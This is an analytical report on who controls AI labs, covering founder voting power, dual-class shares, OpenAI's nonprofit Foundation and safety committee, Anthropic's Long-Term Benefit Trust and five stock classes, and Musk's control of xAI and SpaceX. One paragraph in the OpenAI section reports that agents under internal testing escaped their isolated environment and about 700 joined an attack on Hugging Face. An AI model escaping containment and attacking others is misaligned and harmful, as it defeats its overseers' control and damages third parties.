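Founders' position on start-up boards has also improved. After the second funding round, investors controlled 60% of boards among start-ups that raised their first round in 2003, but about 25% among those that did so in 2013. Ewens and Malenko also found that investors were less likely to control the board where venture capital was plentiful, which fits the bargaining explanation for dual-class offerings.

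A founder who loses control of the board can still regain control of the company when it goes public. Aggarwal and colleagues had data on the earlier boards of 14 venture-backed companies that went public with a founder in control through dual-class shares. Investors had controlled the board at 57% of them, compared with 43% of the single-class companies. Founders tend to get their extra votes late. Aggarwal and colleagues read the charters of 56 large dual-class start-ups and found that 43 created the structure only as they prepared to go public, on average about nine months beforehand. Facebook was early, creating its structure three years before it went public.

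### Do dual-class technology companies perform better?

Dual-class technology companies have done well for investors in their first three years of trading. Ritter calculated returns over that period, starting from the closing price on the first day, for companies that went public between 1980 and 2024. He compared each one with an established company of similar market value and book-to-market ratio (the accounting value of equity divided by its market value). The 309 dual-class technology companies beat their matches by an average of 18.6 percentage points, while the 3,025 single-class ones trailed theirs by an average of 2.4 points.

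Extra votes did not necessarily cause the difference, because share structures are not assigned at random. Founders can insist on extra votes mainly when investors are competing for their company, so dual-class companies are more likely to have looked promising from the start. The first-day price should already reflect what investors could see, but founders may have known more than investors did, and those who expected great success had the most reason to keep control.

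About 20% of the single-class technology companies went public in 1999 or 2000, at the height of the dot-com bubble, compared with 13% of the dual-class ones. Matching companies on size and book-to-market ratio may not fully remove the effect of the crash that followed.

Outside technology, dual-class companies had only a slight advantage. They trailed their matches by 12.1 points, while single-class companies trailed theirs by 13.8. The gap would probably be bigger if extra votes generally made companies better investments. Extra votes could still help technology companies, whose founders may have plans that outsiders find hard to judge, but Ritter's averages don't show whether the votes helped or the companies were better to begin with. Three years is also too short to show whether the drawbacks of founder control grow as a company ages.

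### The missing base rate

The right base rate for founder control depends on which companies are used for comparison. A technology company going public now has a 40% to 50% chance of having dual-class shares. The chance that a founder controls the company through those shares is lower. The closest available figure is 19%, for offerings in all industries in 2017–2019, and the share is probably higher for technology companies today. Investors usually control the board of a start-up that has raised four rounds of venture capital.

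None of these researchers measured how often founders cede control to a disinterested body. Aggarwal and colleagues sorted dual-class companies by who controlled them, but had no category for such a body, and they did not sort single-class companies. Ritter's counts do not separate companies controlled by such a body from those controlled by founders. Anthropic has five classes of stock, as Lichtenberg describes, so by Ritter's definition it is dual-class, like Meta. Researchers who read hundreds of filings would probably have created a category for a common type of controller, so the lack of one suggests that such arrangements are rare, though it does not show that there were none.

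The closest parallel in the data to ceded control at AI labs is the independent director with a tie-breaking vote on a start-up's board. Ewens and Malenko found that neither founders nor investors had a board majority at 36% of start-ups at the second round of financing. The independent directors in their study have no ties to the investors and are neither founders nor employees, but they may own stock in the start-up, and they usually hold one seat rather than a majority. Ewens and Malenko argue that founders and investors accept a neutral tie-breaker because each side fears that the other would otherwise exploit it. This arrangement protects the people with money or work invested in the company, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI said they wanted to protect the public.

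## What control did OpenAI's founders give up?

OpenAI's founders never had the voting control that Zuckerberg has at Meta, so they mostly gave up the chance to get it. They started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no stockholders and so no votes for founders to own. When they later needed a company that could raise billions of dollars, they rejected terms that would have let one co-founder, Elon Musk, control it, and eventually put it under the nonprofit's board. In November 2023 that board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not prevent his return. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has appointed all the directors of the commercial company, although most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

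### A nonprofit without shares

In November 2015, a few weeks before OpenAI's launch, Altman emailed Musk a plan for its board. Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would be directors, and the board would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published these emails, and many later ones, to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit.

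The plan gave the founders three of the board's five seats, so they would have controlled it at first. But a seat on a nonprofit board gives a founder much weaker control than a block of shares does. Founders cannot sell their seats or leave them to their children, and each has one vote no matter how much money they have put in.

### The 2017 dispute over control

The founders soon decided that donations would not be enough. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at many tasks, would take somewhat less than $10 billion of hardware. That summer he, Musk, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, agreed that OpenAI's next step should be a for-profit company. They then spent about six weeks negotiating who would control it.

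Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the company. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50% to 60%. In mid-September Musk proposed a board on which investors in the first round, which was mostly his own money, would appoint four directors. Ordinary stockholders would elect three more, and he expected those seats would in practice go to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

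However, Musk's terms did not guarantee that the board would grow. Adding a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of them could have blocked it. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven and retained their majority for as long as he wanted.

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting the terms, but on September 20 they wrote to Musk and Altman that these gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. They noted that he insisted on being chief executive while saying he hated the job. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, because once the company was close to AGI, the company would matter much more than any person who might quit.

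They also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons kept changing, and they asked how AGI related to his political goals. They admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they were thinking about the value of their own equity. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying.

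These emails show that the founders objected to control by one person, but not that they wanted to give up control themselves. They had been willing to accept effective control of three board seats. In a private journal that November, Brockman still listed a for-profit company with an "appropriate control structure" as the first choice, ahead of a well-funded nonprofit. He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

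Musk's lawyers used the journal as evidence that the others had deceived him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replies that Brockman worried about making a promise he might break, and that he never made the promise. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and had an obvious interest in making Musk look bad. Its account of what Musk said on calls, including that he talked about his children controlling AGI, deserves more caution than his own emails, which state his terms for the board plainly.

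Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. He later founded a rival lab, xAI, which he controls.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had broken its promise to remain a nonprofit. He asked for up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury in Oakland, California, took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The jury decided only the questions about time limits, not whether the founders had wrongly enriched themselves at the charity's expense. Musk said the next day that he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

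### The 2019 structure

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors and give employees equity, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

Investors and employees could own a share of the profits but could not elect the nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Nobody, including OpenAI's founders, could buy a vote for directors. Outsiders can buy votes at Google and Meta, though never enough to outvote their founders.

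Altman held no equity directly. OpenAI said in 2023 that his only interest was a small indirect one, through a fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to lead. In an interview with Bloomberg that June, he said that no one person should be trusted with AI. He said he neither had nor wanted super-voting shares, and that it was important that the board could fire him.

He gave up little at the time by refusing extra votes, because no shares in the subsidiary elected the board. Going without equity was a real sacrifice, given what OpenAI is now worth. In 2024 the board discussed giving him a stake, but the October 2025 restructuring did not include one. OpenAI has not mentioned any special votes for him in its published descriptions of the new structure either, but as a private company it does not have to publish a full list of its shareholders.

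### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders had ceded control to the board as a body, but in November 2023 three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, still held half of its six seats. The other directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On November 17, Sutskever joined these three outsiders in dismissing Altman and removing Brockman as chair. If the three founders had voted together, the outsiders would not have had a majority.

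The directors needed no one's permission to do this, since there were no stockholders who could vote them out. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

The directors had full legal control of OpenAI, but they did not control the people and computers it depended on. Microsoft supplied the computers and offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who regretted his vote, was one of them. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

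Altman returned within days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. The old directors formally chose their successors, as the rules provided, but they negotiated the choice with Altman, whom they had fired.

At the time, the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of its material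 came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The firm attributed it to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker notes. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that they had acted too hastily, without a full inquiry or any warning to major stakeholders. OpenAI never published the review itself.

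These accounts overlap. Toner's complaint was also about trust, and a part-time board has to rely on the chief executive for most of what it knows about safety. The accounts differ mainly on whether the lapses were serious enough to justify firing him. The published evidence does not settle that, but it shows that the directors badly misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react.

### The OpenAI Foundation

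In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit would have kept a stake and run charitable programmes, with no more say than any other minority stockholder. Former employees and others objected, as did the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI operates and is incorporated. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring on October 28.

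The business is now a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit is the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the equity when the deal closed, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. Sales of new stock have since diluted the Foundation's stake to about 23%. The dilution does not reduce its control, because only the Foundation holds Class N stock, which carries the power to appoint directors.

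According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Class N stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. It also means the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create most kinds of new stock with a vote in electing directors. Altman would therefore need the Foundation's agreement to gain founder control through a new class of shares, as Anthropic's founders did.

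Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, points out that stockholders, as well as the Foundation, can remove directors. They need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This would be difficult. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement, so investors could not install their own candidates, though they could use the threat of removal to discourage directors from putting the mission first.

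The Foundation lost a good deal compared with the 2019 structure. Its board used to run the business and could put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Now it chooses directors who must give the mission sole priority on safety and security, but may weigh it against stockholders' interests on other matters. The cap on investors' returns is also gone, and in its place the Foundation received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for speed when caution might serve the public better.

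### A committee that can stop a release

The Foundation's most direct power over the business belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's procedures, an internal advisory group assesses a new model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The agreement with California lets the committee overrule that decision and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. Under the agreement, the committee will also have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right.

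The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in the Musk trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice. He said that its requests for more data had held up other models and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomes this testimony but notes that the public does not know which models the committee delayed, or why.

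In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. The power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, because it happened during internal testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but it can act on a problem during development only if someone reports it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about earlier escapes. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any dedicated staff.

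### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Taylor chairs both. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, joined only the Foundation's board. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

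This weakens the power to appoint and remove directors more than any clause in the agreement does. If the company's board approved something that harmed the mission, the Foundation's board would need six votes, a majority, to replace the company's directors. At least four of those votes would have to come from people who sit on the board that made the decision. Altman, the chief executive, is one of the nine and so has a vote on both boards.

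The agreement contains several remedies. Kolter, as chair of the safety committee, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information the board does. Christiano also attends as a non-voting observer. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain questions this, because Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers large enough to feature on its website.

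Christiano's appointment may not fully meet California's condition. The agreement required "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. OpenAI described this as an existing director moving off the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the two boards by one. Christiano was an outsider, and his appointment did not move any existing director off either board.

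Kolter and Christiano are likely to be more useful as watchdogs than as voters. They can read what the company's directors read and have the expertise to recognise a dangerous decision, but together they have only two of eleven votes. Kolter could also be outvoted on his own committee. When OpenAI announced the committee's members in 2024, the others were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, who all now serve on both boards.

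The attorneys general are probably the stronger check. They can go to court if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission, for example by refusing to remove a director who undermines it. California's attorney general also has a right to regular meetings with OpenAI. The board that fired Altman in 2023 had no such backing. But an attorney general cannot appoint a director or stop employees from leaving.

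### Control after a public offering

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a public offering, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). OpenAI said it had not decided on the timing, and Altman said in September that the offering would not take place before 2027.

The agreement with California does not end the Foundation's control when the company goes public. The Foundation keeps its powers as long as it holds the Class N stock, and selling ordinary shares to the public would not change who appoints the directors. But the Foundation's board may give up the Class N stock. The Foundation would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to any material reduction in its rights. The notice would leave time to sue, but the agreement does not give the attorney general a veto.

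Investors may press for such a change before they buy, and most of the directors who would have to approve it also sit on the board of the company seeking the money. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive an offering. When the filing becomes public, it will have to describe the voting rights of each class of stock and disclose any shares Altman owns.

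## What did Anthropic's founders give up, and what did they keep when it went public?

Anthropic's founders gave up the power to choose most of the company's directors, and they did not take it back when the company went public in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects four of the seven directors. But the offering gave the founders their first guaranteed majority of the general stockholder vote. Although they own only about 9% of the company, they can now elect the other three directors and block a merger or a change to the charter. They gained this power mostly at the expense of investors, although the Trust lost some power too.

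### The 2023 design

The founders planned early on to cede control. Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime Anthropic asked lawyers and academics to look for weaknesses in the plan, and in 2023 it replaced the committee with the Trust.

Anthropic justified the Trust by pointing to externalities, which are a transaction's costs and benefits to people outside it, such as the harm factory smoke does to neighbours. It argued that AI might have larger externalities than any earlier technology, including threats to national security and to humanity as a whole, and that the law had not yet adapted. Directors normally answer only to stockholders, but the Trust would make most of Anthropic's directors answer to someone else as well.

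The company had extreme situations in mind, such as one where it could beat its rivals to market by skimping on tests for catastrophic risks. Trustees who choose the directors could make sure that executives had no incentive to do that.

To give the trustees this power, Anthropic created Class T stock, which only the Trust can hold and which lets it elect a set number of directors. Morley and colleagues explain that this number started at one of five and was to rise to two and then three. Each increase would come after a certain time or once the company had raised a certain amount of money, and Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years regardless. The company wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure, and it thought a young company works best with few people to consult. The delay also kept the founders and investors in control of the board while Anthropic was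 growing fastest.

The Trust is a "purpose trust", an unusual legal form in which the trustees must pursue a stated purpose instead of serving beneficiaries. Its purpose, like the company's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In most trusts, beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Here, the trust agreement lets the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough hold the trustees to their purpose. The public has no such right, even though the Trust exists for its benefit.

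The trustees also have the right to ask the company for any information reasonably related to their work, although it may withhold confidential customer data or refuse requests that would cost far more than they are worth. Anthropic must also warn them before it takes certain major steps. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else. The trustees cannot veto such a step themselves, but the warning gives them time to press their directors to stop it.

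### How the trustees used their votes

The trustees appointed their first director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024. They added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025 and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in early 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the Trust's right to elect four of seven directors to a charter from February 2026. On April 14 the trustees filled the fourth seat with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

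Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, says the Trust only "kinda" elects a majority of the board. Liddell's appointment is one reason for doubt. Anthropic announced it without mentioning the Trust, and loops had to work out by elimination that he held one of the Trust's seats. The trustees may have picked him themselves or just agreed to someone the company wanted.

The majority then lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trustees had not replaced him by October 7. That left three of their appointees and three other directors on the board. Common stockholders had elected chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and investors with voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. If the six split evenly, Dario Amodei could break the tie.

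This was a bad time to leave a board seat empty. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its offering documents in June, and by August it was preparing to give its founders extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The new shares needed a charter amendment, which the board has to approve. Without a fourth director, the Trust's appointees could not have stopped the amendment if the other three directors had supported it. It is unclear whether the appointees wanted to stop it.

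The Trust has also had empty seats. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left it in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Two of the five seats were open until Chris Stubbs joined in October, and one was still open at the time of the offering.

Even so, the Trust had changed who controlled the board before Anthropic went public. Investors usually control a start-up's board by the fourth round of financing. Anthropic had reached its Series H round by May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, but its investors still elected only one of seven directors. The founders gave up seats they might have kept, but in most companies that had raised so much money, investors would have taken many of those seats.

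### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The public and private buyers received different classes of stock, and Anthropic has three other classes that nobody can buy.

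| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
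| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The Class F share does not have a fixed number of votes. If all the Class A shares together have *a* votes, the Class F share has *f* votes, where

f / (f + a) = 0.501, so f ≈ 1.004a

If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share gains slightly more than a billion votes.

The founders can use these votes as they like only if most of them agree. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the members of the company that holds the share as the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic says it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Unlike Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei cannot decide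 a vote alone. Even with his sister's support, he needs two more founders for a majority of the seven.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, their company must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes go to it too, and the result is the same as if the Class F share did not exist. This will probably be rare, because when seven people vote yes or no, one side always has at least four. The rule matters only if somebody abstains or leaves, or if there are more than two options.

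The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained members for 90 days. Until then, the founders who stay keep the full 50.1%, so if only three were left, two of them could decide how to use it. The arrangement lacks the fixed end date that Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend, and it could last for decades.

When the share lapses, outsiders will still find it hard to take over the board. Its members will move to staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. The Trust's share has no expiry date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to run it after that.

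### A 9% stake and most of the votes

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, for a total of 1.68 billion. The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*), which implies about 18 billion shares. The founders therefore own about 9% of the company. Their stake was worth $139 billion at the offer price, or roughly $20 billion each.

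Another figure leads to almost the same result. Shortly before the offering, Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable giving. This implies about 17 billion shares at the time, and the public and private sales then added roughly 1.4 billion.

The founders' Class A shares also give them some of the other 49.9% of the vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. If all of that is Class N stock, then about 12 billion Class A shares remain after also subtracting the charitable fund's. The founders own about 14% of these, which adds 7 percentage points to their 50.1%. If they all vote the same way, they have about 57% of the general vote. Zuckerberg has 60.8% at Meta, with a larger stake of about 13.5%. (Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities that own Anthropic stock, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits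 show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, so the founders' total is probably a little higher.)

By the same estimate, the public investors who paid $94 billion in the offering received about 6% of the company and 5% of the vote. Anthropic warned them in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. If they had ten-vote shares like Zuckerberg's, keeping that pledge would make them lose control. Their combined vote would fall from about 62% to 22%, because the shares they gave away would drop to one vote each. The Class F share avoids this, much as Facebook's abandoned 2016 plan would have done for Zuckerberg. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes.

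After giving away 80%, the seven founders would own less than 2% of Anthropic and still have a majority of the general vote. Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about founders with small stakes would then apply to them. But with so little stock left, they would also gain less from putting profit ahead of safety.

### Who decides what

| Matter | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Four directors | The Trust | One of the four needs a further approval |
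| Three directors | The founders, through the general vote | Class A holders decide if the founders cannot agree |
| A merger | The board proposes it and stockholders approve it | The founders can block it, and so can a majority of the board |
| A charter change | The board proposes it and stockholders approve it | As for a merger, but some changes also need the approval of the class they affect |
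| Hiring or firing the chief executive | A majority of the board | The Trust and the founders act only through the directors they elect |
| Daily management | The chief executive and other executives | The board supervises them, and the trustees have no authority here |

The Trust has the narrowest possible majority on the board, with four directors to the founders' three. If the founders' three directors vote together, they need only one of the Trust's four to win, so all four would have to agree to dismiss Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes. The Trust loses its working majority if one of its directors hesitates or one of its seats is empty, as happened after Kreps resigned.

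It is also unclear which decisions reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's safety committee has written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, and in October 2026 both of its members, Narasimhan and Liddell, held seats that the Trust fills. They can raise concerns with the board, but Anthropic has not announced that they can stop a release.

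### Did the founders take power from investors or from the Trust?

Investors lost the most. Before the offering, they had a director of their own. The founders' majority now decides who fills that seat and the two that common stockholders used to fill. Without the Class F share, the founders would have had only about 14% of the general vote, and the other Class A holders could have elected all three directors. Those holders could also have rejected a merger the founders wanted, or approved one that the board had agreed to but the founders opposed.

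Amazon and Google have even less say, because their Class N shares have no general vote. Together they own about 28% of Anthropic, three times as much as the founders. But they can influence the company in other ways. Google has agreed to provide another $10 billion of financing if Anthropic meets certain conditions, and Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Zinner points out that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but adds that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft's part in Altman's return to OpenAI shows how much a supplier can matter in a crisis.

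The Trust kept its four board seats, and investors cannot have a majority while it holds them. But its position is weaker in one respect, because its choice for one of those seats can now go to an employee vote, which could decide who controls the board.

Any merger or charter change that the Trust's directors propose now needs the consent of the seven founders, who work closely together. Their veto could help the Trust's directors turn down a takeover that other stockholders favour, but it would hurt the Trust if the trustees ever wanted to reduce the founders' power.

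In its filing, Anthropic defended the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Page made a similar case at Google in 2004. The argument is weaker at Anthropic because the Trust already prevents investors from choosing most of the board. If the company had wanted only to keep investors from interfering, it could have given the 50.1% to the Trust.

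There is a reasonable case against doing that. The Trust's five part-time trustees, who choose their own successors, would then have elected all seven directors and controlled the stockholder vote. Nobody could easily have corrected them if they had proved careless or incompetent. Dividing power between the Trust and the founders lets each restrain the other, but this works only if the trustees are willing to oppose the founders when necessary, which critics of the Trust doubt.

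### How independent are the trustees?

The founders helped choose the first trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Frazier calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He thinks the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission, but could also raise questions about the trustees' independence.

This objection is weaker than it was in 2023, because only one of the original five trustees, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving at the time of the offering. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and chairs the Trust. Another of the five, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The founders probably still have some influence, though, because the original trustees helped choose their successors. The trustees must now also give the board's nominating committee advance notice of new appointments.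 Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which Nasdaq allows because Anthropic is a controlled company.

Cuéllar's move may be a better reason for concern. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, although Anthropic (2026) describes its trustees as independent of management and investors. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. A rule against hiring trustees for a few years after they leave would remove the temptation.

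Critics also complained for years that they could not check how much power the trustees had. Anthropic described the Trust publicly in 2023 but kept the trust agreement private. As late as October 7, 2026, loops was asking the company to publish it, along with a separate voting agreement that might have restricted which directors the Trust could appoint. Anthropic filed the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders on October 26 as part of its offering documents. The filing largely answers the complaint about the trust agreement, but for more than three years the public had only the company's description of it.

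The most serious doubt is whether other people can override the Trust. The September 2026 charter did not contain the supermajority override that Anthropic had described in 2023, and it required the Trust's agreement even to convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock. loops therefore concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the October filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. If he is right, the main threat to the Trust comes from inside the company rather than from public investors. Employees might not be much of a safeguard, since most of OpenAI's sided with Altman against the board, and Anthropic's could well side with Dario Amodei, their chief executive, if the Trust's directors tried to dismiss him.

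The trustees' expertise is another weak point. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it listed AI safety first among the fields its trustees would know, and Christiano was a leading safety researcher. The four trustees at the time of the offering were Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees like these are well placed to notice a chief executive misleading the board, but they would find it harder to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release, and might have to rely on advice from the executives they are supposed to check.

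## Do the founders of other AI labs give up control?

Most founders of other AI labs do not give up control. Among the leading AI developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have given the power to choose most directors to a body that founders and investors do not control. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, Liang Wenfeng owns most of DeepSeek, and Mira Murati can reportedly outvote all the other directors of Thinking Machines Lab combined. After selling their lab to Google, DeepMind's founders tried for years to make it more independent, but Google refused.

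### xAI and SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023, five years after he left OpenAI's board. He set it up as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. The Decoder explained at the time that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's effect on society every year, and that the company had to publish a report on it.

xAI gave up this status in 2024, according to a CNBC report that Dailymotion summarises. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the change in company filings and accused xAI of having used the status for publicity. xAI had never published an impact report. Hardly anyone noticed the change. In May 2025 Musk's own lawyer still called xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) described it the same way that month.

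Dropping the status ended a duty to the public but did not shift any voting power, since Musk controlled xAI before and after. In March 2025 xAI bought X, his social network, and in February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) accounts for both deals as transactions "between entities under common control", so Musk almost certainly controlled both sides of each.

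According to SpaceX's filing for its public offering in June 2026, Musk would hold 82.3% of the votes if the banks running the offering bought all the extra stock they were entitled to. SpaceX later announced that they had. Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX* puts his economic stake at 48.4%, higher than the 42% that critics cited before the offering.

The holders of SpaceX's ten-vote Class B shares also elect a majority of its directors by themselves. The Trust's seats at Anthropic work in much the same way, but at SpaceX the founder, Musk, holds most of the class. By the filing's figures, he could sell about 73% of his Class B shares before he held less than half of the combined vote, a much larger proportion than Zuckerberg or Google's founders could sell. Even then, he would choose most of the board as long as he held more Class B votes than everyone else combined.

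Only a Class B vote can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) reported that the overseers of several investment funds objected to this in a letter before the offering, pointing out that he could be fired only if he voted against himself.

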